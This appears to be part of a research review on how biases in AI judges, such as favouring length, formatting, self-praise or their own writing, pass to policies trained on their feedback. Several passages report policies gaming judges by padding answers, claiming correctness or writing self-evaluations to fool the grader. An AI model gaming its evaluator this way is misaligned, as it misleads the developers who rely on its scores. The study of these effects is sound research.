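DPO and GRPO can both affect answer length by themselves. In the DPO formula, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its words. The same average change per word therefore moves the sum three times as far for a 300-word answer as for a 100-word one, so differences in length can strongly influence training. GRPO, in its original form, divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 words is then penalized only a tenth as much per word as an equally bad answer of 100 words, which can make wrong answers longer even if the judge ignores length.

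Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO:

| Model size | Average length before DPO, in words | Average length after DPO, in words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 204 | 283 | 39% |
| 13 billion | 193 | 277 | 44% |
| 70 billion | 184 | 267 | 45% |

The preference data for this training came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in a version of UltraFeedback averaged 198 words and the rejected ones 175. The policies' answers became longer, as these labels would lead us to expect. But no policy was trained on length-neutral labels for comparison, so DPO itself may have caused part of the increase. GPT-4 may also have preferred some longer answers because they were better.

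Length inflated the apparent benefit of training, but some of the improvement was probably real. On the ordinary AlpacaEval test, DPO raised the three models' win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points. When the reference answers had similar lengths, the gains were still 3.2 to 7.0 points. GPT-4 judged both tests, so this conclusion depends on its verdicts.

### Planted preferences for formatting

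The evidence on formatting is stronger because two groups deliberately introduced a preference and included a comparison run. Zhang and colleagues used reward models instead of prompted judges. They removed answers containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the formatted answer won. Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% when the answers were otherwise identical. The same proportion of bold pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

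The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO under four reward models, including one without any planted pairs. All four policies used bold text and lists more often than before training. Without the unplanted run for comparison, the researchers would have attributed all of this drift to the planted preference. The reward model with extra bold pairs did lead to more bold text than the unplanted one. The unplanted reward model had a slight preference for bold text, which may explain part of the increase in bold. It had almost no measured preference for lists, but lists became more common too. DPO may have caused this, or the reward model may have favoured something else that often appeared in answers with lists.

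In a further experiment, the reward model kept grading new answers as the policy changed, which strengthened the drift. Training on 20,000 pairs this way increased formatting about as much as training on 60,000 pairs graded all at once. Every reward model in this experiment had a planted preference, so the experiment doesn't show how much formatting would have increased without one.

Wang and colleagues tested a prompted judge in CHERRL, their environment for planting biases. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The comparison runs used the same judge without the bonus. A bonus for a specific output format changed the policy on instruction-following prompts but not on medical questions. They suspect the format was too rare in medical answers for the policy to discover the bonus in the time available.

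In the comparison runs, the policy's score on a separate test of instruction following rose from 31.7 to 33.3 after training without a bonus, but fell to 27.3 with the format bonus. GRPO alone therefore can't explain the decline. However, the judge's planted preference was for a format stricter than markdown in general. Even when the researchers directly asked the untrained policy for that format, it succeeded in only 66% of attempts. A judge that simply prefers bullet points might be easier to exploit.

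Neither group deliberately introduced a preference for length. But in a separate experiment, graders that rewarded long answers made policies write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

### Training on high-scoring but biased answers

A judge can also influence a policy by selecting the examples for SFT. Gao and colleagues tested this with answers that contained a deliberate flaw but still received high scores. GPT-4o added features such as padding, irrelevant details or references to authority to 50 good answers, and kept revising each one until it scored at least 9 out of 10 with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the flawed answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on clean answers to the same questions. Both copies then answered 92 new questions:

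| Fine-tuning examples | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 flawed answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |

By GPT-4o's scores, the flawed examples helped only half as much as the clean ones. JudgeLM, a smaller model trained for grading, gave the policy trained on flawed answers a slightly higher score. Gao and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM favors the style of the flawed answers, but it preferred the policy trained on clean answers on two harder sets of questions. The gap in GPT-4o's scores also nearly disappeared when the researchers added 1,000 ordinary examples to both training sets, with 8.74 for clean and 8.79 for flawed.

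The experiment shows that high-scoring examples can be worse training material than they appear. SFT avoids the length effects of DPO and GRPO, and the clean examples are a good comparison. But the researchers mixed several kinds of flaw and didn't report how long the policies' answers were, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policies learned to pad them.

### Rubrics, self-praise and flattery

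A rubric can make answers longer even if the judge has no preference for length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud and colleagues, trained policies on medical and scientific questions and used a panel of three other judges to evaluate them. In one result, summarised in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), training raised the answers' completeness score by 1.07 points but lowered their conciseness score by 2.91 points, and their factual correctness and overall quality also fell. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

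The rubric explains much of the increase in length. About 90% of its weight went to criteria that require an answer to include something, such as the fact that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Others required advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can satisfy by adding a standard disclaimer. The policy earned more reward by including more items, and little in the rubric penalised the extra length. The length figures compare the policy only with its own starting point, so the training algorithm may also have contributed. Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would have rewarded longer answers, so the increase alone would be poor evidence that the judge is biased towards verbosity.

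Policies can also learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote evidence for each content criterion it marked as satisfied, the average score for the same answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The stricter instructions could have lowered the scores of honest answers too, so the claims may not account for the whole drop. Late in one training run, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41% of the prompts, so on those prompts the rubric score did not reward a good answer more than one that only claimed to be good.

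The CHERRL experiments support the idea that rewarding self-praise can damage a policy. When the researchers added a bonus for self-praise, the policy exploited it on both sets of prompts. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the score in the comparison run without the bonus rose to 47.4.

Developers have reported similar behaviour with judges whose biases nobody planted. Wang and colleagues cite six reports of policies exploiting judges. The problems include length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* mentions work by He and colleagues, who saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. The researchers then added criteria against this to the rubric.

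Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned partly by comparing its own answers. According to DigitalOcean, the rubrics it used included rules against opening with praise and against justifying the answer. These rules suggest that the developers had seen or expected these habits, but they don't show how common the habits were.

Controlled evidence on flattery is scarcer. The closest test in CHERRL planted a bonus for phrases that wish the reader well. The policy exploited the bonus on medical questions but not on instruction-following prompts. Good wishes are not the same as praise or agreement, so this result is weak evidence on whether a judge that favors flattery would produce a flattering policy.

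## Do judges favour their own writing, and does their feedback make policies write like them?

A judge can favour a whole style of writing, including its own, as well as single features such as length. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above others of equal quality. If training passes this preference on to policies, they should drift towards the style of the model that grades them. Many researchers have measured self-preference in judges, and recent work has sharply lowered their estimates. Very few have tested whether a judge's self-preference changes how a policy writes.

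### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own text because they can recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model its own summary and one by another model or a person, without naming the writers. In one prompt they asked the model which summary was better, and in another they asked which one it had written.

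GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and all three models tended to prefer their own. The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but the judges' verdicts contradicted each other. For each pair of models, the chances the two judges gave their own summaries of being better added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge must have overrated its own work. For example, GPT-4 might give its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's.

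The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles, which raised their accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with this accuracy. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same trend. This is consistent with recognition causing preference, but another factor could affect both. For example, fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident, and greater confidence pushes both scores away from 50%. The researchers also tested the models with each summary labelled as the wrong author's. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled as their own, but on the other the labels made no clear difference.

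Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation. A language model gives its own answers a high probability, so a judge that favours probable text will favour its own answers without recognising them. They first measured self-preference on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, using the formula

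P(judge prefers its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge prefers the other answer | people preferred the other).

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight judges, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520. Like the verbosity measure from 2023, this formula treats every human vote as correct, so voters' mistakes can inflate the score. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If voters picked the worse answer in 7% of pairs, regardless of which model wrote it, a judge that always picked the better answer would also score about 0.52.

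Wataoka and colleagues tested their explanation by computing each answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a given model. Four of six open models favoured the more probable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. But the test couldn't include GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because its probabilities weren't available.

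*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found much less of this preference in two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, tested at each stage of their training. Each model judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. At equal length, the OLMo-2 judges leaned slightly towards the more predictable story and the Zephyr judges towards the less predictable one, but most of these estimates were compatible with no preference. A preference for predictable text may therefore depend on the judge and the task.

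### When its own answer really is better

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. The judges saw each pair in both orders.

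On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5 72B as judge chose its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time (the legitimate share). When only the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time (the harmful rate).

Both figures can be high because they count different pairs. If a judge always picks its own answer, and that answer is right in 97 of 100 pairs, its legitimate share is 97%. But it also picks its own answer in the three pairs where that answer is wrong, so its harmful rate is 100%. The legitimate share therefore depends heavily on how well the model solves the problems, and a high value doesn't rule out a strong bias.

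The harmful rate can mislead too. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which solution is right, and might find the same faulty reasoning convincing in another model's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The competing, better answer stayed the same. Self-preference is then the difference

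P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer).

They repeated four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, on 37,448 pairs. For questions without an answer key, they relied on other language models to decide which answer was better. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer, in percentage points |
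|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, the new baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, which undermines the best-known early example. The bias persisted mainly in larger models, in the Qwen2.5 family and on factual questions. Some of these figures are based on few cases, such as 20 mathematics problems for Qwen2.5 72B.

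The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter baseline, found that reasoning helped inconsistently and sometimes increased self-preference in Qwen models.

For training, the stricter baseline may remove too much of the bias. If a judge favours probable text whoever wrote it, other models' inferior answers can benefit too, and subtracting the baseline cancels that part of the bias. This is reasonable for testing whether a judge treats its own answers specially. But a policy can exploit any favoured feature it can reproduce, including a style that several models share.

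### What the policy should learn

When a model judges pairs of its own answers, a bonus for authorship goes to both answers and cancels out, but a bonus for probable text still favours whichever answer is more probable.

The size of the effect follows from the objective behind DPO, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. Let the answers be equally good, and let the judge's bias term be λ log π_J(y), where π_J is the probability that the judge would give the answer if it were writing. Then

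π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · π_J(y)^(λ/β).

Suppose λ = β and there are only two possible answers, A and B. The policy starts by writing A 60% of the time, while the judge would write it 20% of the time. After training, the policy writes A 27% of the time, so it has moved towards the judge's style. If the policy is its own judge, it writes A 69% of the time after training, which strengthens its existing preference for A. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a training loop of this kind, in which the reward is the answer's log-probability under the current policy.

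Training can have a similar effect without a biased judge. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers more if they were already probable. So if a policy's answers become more probable under the model it started from, that alone is not evidence that the judge favours its own writing.

### The closest measurements

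*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes training a Qwen model for caregiving conversations with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. The researchers worried that the policy might adopt phrases, sentence lengths or ways of hedging that Qwen models favour. They scored the finished policy with both the Qwen judge and a DeepSeek model, then compared the scores. The comparison can show whether an unrelated judge agrees about the answers' quality, but not whether the policy's style changed.

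*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) used a Qwen judge to reward mathematics policies for finding different approaches to a problem, and compared them with a policy rewarded only for quality. A GPT model that took no part in training rated the policies rewarded for diversity as less diverse than the comparison policy. The Qwen judge gave lower diversity scores than the GPT model to policies trained without its feedback, but higher scores to the policies trained with it. Those policies had evidently learned to satisfy this particular judge, but the experiment didn't measure whether they wrote more like Qwen.

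Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied an extreme case in which the training data always favoured the model's own latest answers. They used DPO to give a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later round, the preferred answers all came from the latest version of the model and the rejected ones all came from the original. The traits often grew stronger when training continued from the latest version, in some runs until they reached an extreme, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model.

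This resembles the earlier case of a judge that favours the first slot when new answers always appear there. Roe and colleagues intended the experiment to model users who always prefer recent outputs. A real self-preferring judge would have a weaker effect, especially when both answers come from the same version of the policy. But the experiment suggests that a small preference could accumulate over several rounds of training.

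Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the change in style most directly. They calculated each story's surprise score, the average negative log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), under both the family's fully trained model and its base model, the version before any fine-tuning. The table shows the trained model's score minus the base model's, so a negative number means that the story is more probable under the trained model:

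| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.434 | +0.243 |
| After SFT | −0.121 | −0.139 |
| After DPO | −0.567 | −0.325 |

The models from the first and last stages score some of their own stories, which exaggerates the difference between the two stages. But the same trend appears in the OLMo-2 stories from the SFT and DPO stages, which neither scoring model wrote. Some of the change is ordinary chatbot style. After training, the stories also became less surprising to the other family's base model, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, and almost all of this drop came with SFT, before any preference training.

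The models' preferences as judges hardly changed. When they were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data don't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The study compared stages of training rather than judges, so it can't show whether a judge's self-preference caused the change in writing. It does show that a model's writing can become more typical of its family while its preferences as a judge stay nearly the same.

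### Models that judge themselves

A judge's preference for its own style has the most opportunity to reinforce itself when the judge and the policy are the same model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way. After SFT on human-written examples, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. DPO then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest, and the resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

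| Version | Average answer length, in characters | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher win rates when GPT-4 was the judge. The researchers also preferred the later versions by growing margins in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, so some of the improvement was probably real. The model's agreement with human rankings rose slightly, which suggests that its judgement did not collapse, but the researchers did not test whether it increasingly favoured its own text.

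The lengthening doesn't show self-preference either. DPO or an ordinary length bias could have caused it, and no comparison run used a different judge. The simplest version of the probability explanation would predict shorter answers, since each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. The rubric also awarded the fourth of its five points to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so it would have rewarded a policy for adopting the typical style of an AI assistant even if the judge had no preference for its own writing.

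*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the loop, starting from Llama 3 8B. The model also acted as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own verdicts on the same answer, and DPO then trained it to write verdicts like the winning ones. To keep answers short, the researchers preferred the shortest of the high-scoring answers and rejected the longest of the low-scoring ones. Over four rounds, the average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25% to 39%. When they switched the rule off in the fourth round, answers averaged 2,212 characters, so the choice of pairs affected length even with the same model as judge.

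The judge's biases affected more than the length of the answers. The meta-judge preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds, the judge's average score for answers by the original Llama model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. A meta-judge that favours high scores would be expected to cause such a rise, but there was no run with a neutral meta-judge for comparison. The scores also became less useful for choosing between answers as more of them approached full marks.

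The meta-judge's position bias also grew, from choosing the verdict in the first slot 44% of the time in the first round to 68% in the second, although the researchers showed it both orders and adjusted the results for the imbalance. An ordinary policy can't exploit a judge's preference for a slot, but in this loop training changes the judge as well. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds, and report that the model improved little at evaluating answers it had not written. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a self-judging model can also learn to write wrong answers that it accepts when judging.

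### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy with different self-preferring judges and measured whether its style moved towards each judge's. Researchers could test this with two models of similar ability from unrelated families, A and B. They would keep a frozen copy of each as a judge and train each model once under judge A and once under judge B, with the same prompts and training algorithm in all four runs. Before training, they would have A and B each rewrite the same human-written answers and measure how strongly each judge prefers its own wording when the content is the same.

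After training, they would calculate the surprise score of each policy's answers to new prompts under both frozen models. Let S_A and S_B be the average scores under A and B. The difference G = S_B − S_A is larger when the answers are more typical of A. For each policy, the effect of the judge is then

G after training with judge A − G after training with judge B.

A positive result for both policies would mean that each judge pulls the policy it trains towards its own style. General sharpening and the algorithm's effects on length should be similar in both runs, so they would mostly cancel. The scoring model's input must include the prompt before the answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that, without the prompt, short texts look improbable merely because their opening words are hard to predict. The one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2, compared with about 2 for typical stories.

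Judges A and B might also disagree about what makes a good answer, which could make their policies differ even without self-preference. To check, the researchers could repeat the runs with versions of both judges that have less self-preference. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B when it compares its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity while it runs, reversed up to 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary. But the vectors that achieved this also reversed between 47% and 93% of its justified ones. Fine-tuning with DPO corrected only 49% of the unjustified choices but reversed just 11% of the justified ones, so a DPO-trained judge would make a cleaner comparison.

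As a positive control, the researchers could add a reward bonus for answers that are probable under A and repeat the run with different bonus sizes.

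## Do judges favour students trained by a related model?

A judge that favours its own writing may also favour models that learned to write like it. Developers often train a small model on answers from a stronger one, then have the stronger model or a close relative grade the small model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the small model a student, and they call the inflated scores it may receive from a judge related to the stronger model preference leakage. They point out that AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard (a set of 500 difficult questions) have all used GPT-4 as the judge while ranking models trained on the output of GPT models.

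Most of the evidence on preference leakage concerns students that learned to copy a model's text, but Li and colleagues also ran one small test with students that learned from a model's verdicts.

### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then used SFT to train separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The students started as base models, because a chat version might already have learned from another model's text. The students then answered the questions in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and the three models that had written the training data judged those answers in pairs.

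The preference leakage score compares two judges, i and j, and their two students. Let WR(i,j) be the win rate of model i's student when model j is the judge. The score is

½ [ (WR(i,i) − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ + (WR(j,j) − Aⱼ)/Aⱼ ],

where Aᵢ is the average of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j), and Aⱼ is the average of WR(j,j) and WR(j,i). Suppose that each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate, and that the other judge gives that student 40%. Each student's average is 50%, its own teacher's verdict is 10 points higher, and the score is 10/50 = 20%.

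In one case, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers was compared on AlpacaEval with a student trained on Gemini's answers. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o. The score is 18.4%, which is the average percentage by which each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its mean win rate across the two judges.

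When there are no ties, one student's wins are the other's losses, and the formula simplifies to

(a − b) / [(a + b)(2 − a − b)],

where a is the first student's win rate under its own teacher and b is its win rate under the other judge. If the students are about equally good, the denominator is close to 1 and the score is roughly the gap between the two judges. If one student is much better, the score exaggerates the gap. Win rates of 55% and 45% give a score of 10%, but 95% and 85% give 28%.

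The score doesn't show which judge is wrong. The gap of 18.3 points in the real case could mean that Gemini overrates its student, that GPT-4o overrates its own, or both. A score of zero doesn't prove fairness either. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated GPT-4o's student by ten points, their verdicts would match and the score would not show the bias.

### Which judges and which students

The scores varied greatly between pairs of judges. These are averages over the two benchmarks, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

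| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The three highest rows all include Gemini, and Llama had a clearly positive score only when paired with Gemini. Much of the effect may therefore come from one judge with unusual preferences. But the GPT-4o and Gemini result remained positive when the researchers reworded the judges' prompts, although the Mistral score on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. The result also held in Chinese, where a Qwen3 8B student scored 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

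Li and colleagues then tested looser relationships, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance runs, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student. Whatever the judge favoured was still almost intact after these two rounds of copying. In the family runs, the researchers kept the original training data but changed the judges. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro represented the same series, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro represented older ones. The older models may also be less consistent judges. Random verdicts move every win rate towards 50% and shrink the gap, so the weaker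 relationship may not explain all of the drop to 2.8%.

Smaller students tended to have higher scores. Among Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8% with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% with 8 billion. Among Qwen3 students, it fell from 31.8% with 0.6 billion to 25.6% with 14 billion, but in the Qwen 2.5 family a mid-sized student with 3 billion parameters had the highest score, 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur in every example, such as the format.

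Mixing in other data weakened the effect. The researchers replaced between 30% and 90% of the training answers with text written by people or other models, and the score fell as the teacher's share shrank. They found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

### Style without recognition

Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to a judge's ability to recognise its own text, but recognition doesn't seem to explain preference leakage. When Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, where guessing would give 50%. The students' answers did differ, because a classifier the researchers trained using BERT, a small and much older language model, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge can apparently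 respond to a familiar style without identifying its source.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers to remove their characteristic style, format or wording while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Style and format seem to matter more than wording. However, the researchers didn't include a control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without removing anything. Rewriting alone may have made the students sound more alike, which is the problem that Reber and colleagues' double rewrite addresses.

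Preference leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming, where several answers can be good and style can influence the verdict more.

Training on a teacher's text can shift a student's preferences as well as its style. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) fine-tuned students on a teacher's answers to 5,000 ordinary task questions that contained no explicit opinions about demographic groups. The students still moved towards the teacher's preferences about such groups in every combination of teacher, dataset and student tested.

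### Learning from text and learning from verdicts

The scores so far come from students that imitated a teacher's text. Li and colleagues also compared this method, SFT, with two others, again with Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair. For DPO, they first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written examples. They then took two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose the better one, and trained a separate policy on each model's choices. For in-context learning, they left the student's parameters unchanged and put four of a teacher's answers in the prompt as examples.

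| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on the teacher's choices | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Only the DPO row tests AI feedback. The SFT row shows that judges favour imitations of their own writing, so the 23.6% is not good evidence that training on a judge's verdicts makes a policy cater to that judge.

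The DPO test is close to the missing experiment on self-preference, because two policies started from the same point and learned from different judges. But the researchers measured how the judges rated the policies, not whether each policy's style had moved towards its judge's.

The DPO result is also uncertain. With 805 questions, a win rate on AlpacaEval has a standard error of almost two points, so the score of 2.7% could be chance. The 7.7% on Arena-Hard is less likely to be chance, since a bootstrap test found another pair's score of 7.4% significantly above zero. But rewording the judges' prompt changed the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Llama by six points, and Li and colleagues don't report testing a reworded prompt for DPO.

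Even a reliable positive score wouldn't prove that the feedback was biased, because GPT-4o and Gemini may judge answers by different standards.

The comparison also does not show that verdicts always have a weaker effect than text. The DPO policies may have stayed similar to one another because they shared a stage of training on human writing, which the SFT students did not have. The DPO policies also learned from a fixed set of choices. The drift was stronger in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on formatting, where a reward model kept grading new answers during training.

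### Comparing the judges with people

To find out which judge was wrong, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. The annotators' average agreement was 78.6%. Relative to these votes, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This fits the pattern in the scores, but a win rate based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between the judges are unreliable.

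The researchers also looked for preference leakage in public rankings. AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, placed three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than a ranking based on people's votes. It placed GPT-4 itself one position higher. Vicuna learned from the output of GPT models, so preference leakage would be expected to raise its rank. But the gap of a third of a position compares an average of three models with a single model, and is very weak evidence that preference leakage is a larger problem than a judge's preference for its own output.

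In a separate test, they used pairs of answers on which people had already voted and tried several ways to correct the judge. One answer in each pair counted as the target. Error bias measures how much the judge favours the target relative to people's votes, with a formula equivalent to the one that Wataoka and colleagues used for self-preference:

| Method | Error bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|
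| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the bias from similar held-out examples, then adjusts each verdict to correct for it. It was the only method that helped much, and some bias remained. Paraphrasing didn't help, although rewriting had halved one of the preference leakage scores. The two results are compatible because rewriting can make two judges agree more with each other without making either agree more with people.

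It is less clear which bias this test measured, because the main text and the appendix describe the pairs differently. In the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. In the appendix, each pair set GPT-4's own answer against a student's. If the appendix is right, the calibration mostly reduced a preference for GPT-4's own writing. Voters' mistakes could then also inflate the error bias, as in Wataoka and colleagues' data, because GPT-4 would usually have the better answer.

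A developer can avoid part of the problem by using different judges for training and evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did this for models that rank generated texts by how well they fit cultural norms. When evaluated with the independent judge, a ranker trained directly on the training judge's labels scored 0.577 out of a perfect 1, while a second ranker trained to imitate the first scored 0.771. The researchers suspect that the first ranker learned quirks of its judge that the second did not, but this is only a hypothesis because the two rankers also had different architectures.

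### Favouring relatives and lookalikes

A judge may favour related models even when neither taught the other. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four families of open models, on answers by models from the same four families. No judge graded its own answers. Judges supported their own family's answers more than judges from other families did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points depending on the family. Comparing how one judge treats different families would instead confuse bias with answer quality. By that test, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked unbiased, but only because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. The preference leakage score avoids this error because it also keeps the student fixed and changes the judge.

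Controlling for human ratings did not reduce this family preference. Controlling for the probability the judge assigned to each answer cut the estimate by 61%, which fits the idea that judges favour familiar text. But Awuni and colleagues warn that this figure is not the share of the preference caused by familiarity, since whatever makes an answer probable may also make it good.

Other studies differ on which model families have the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the related GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges gave no consistent advantage to their own families.

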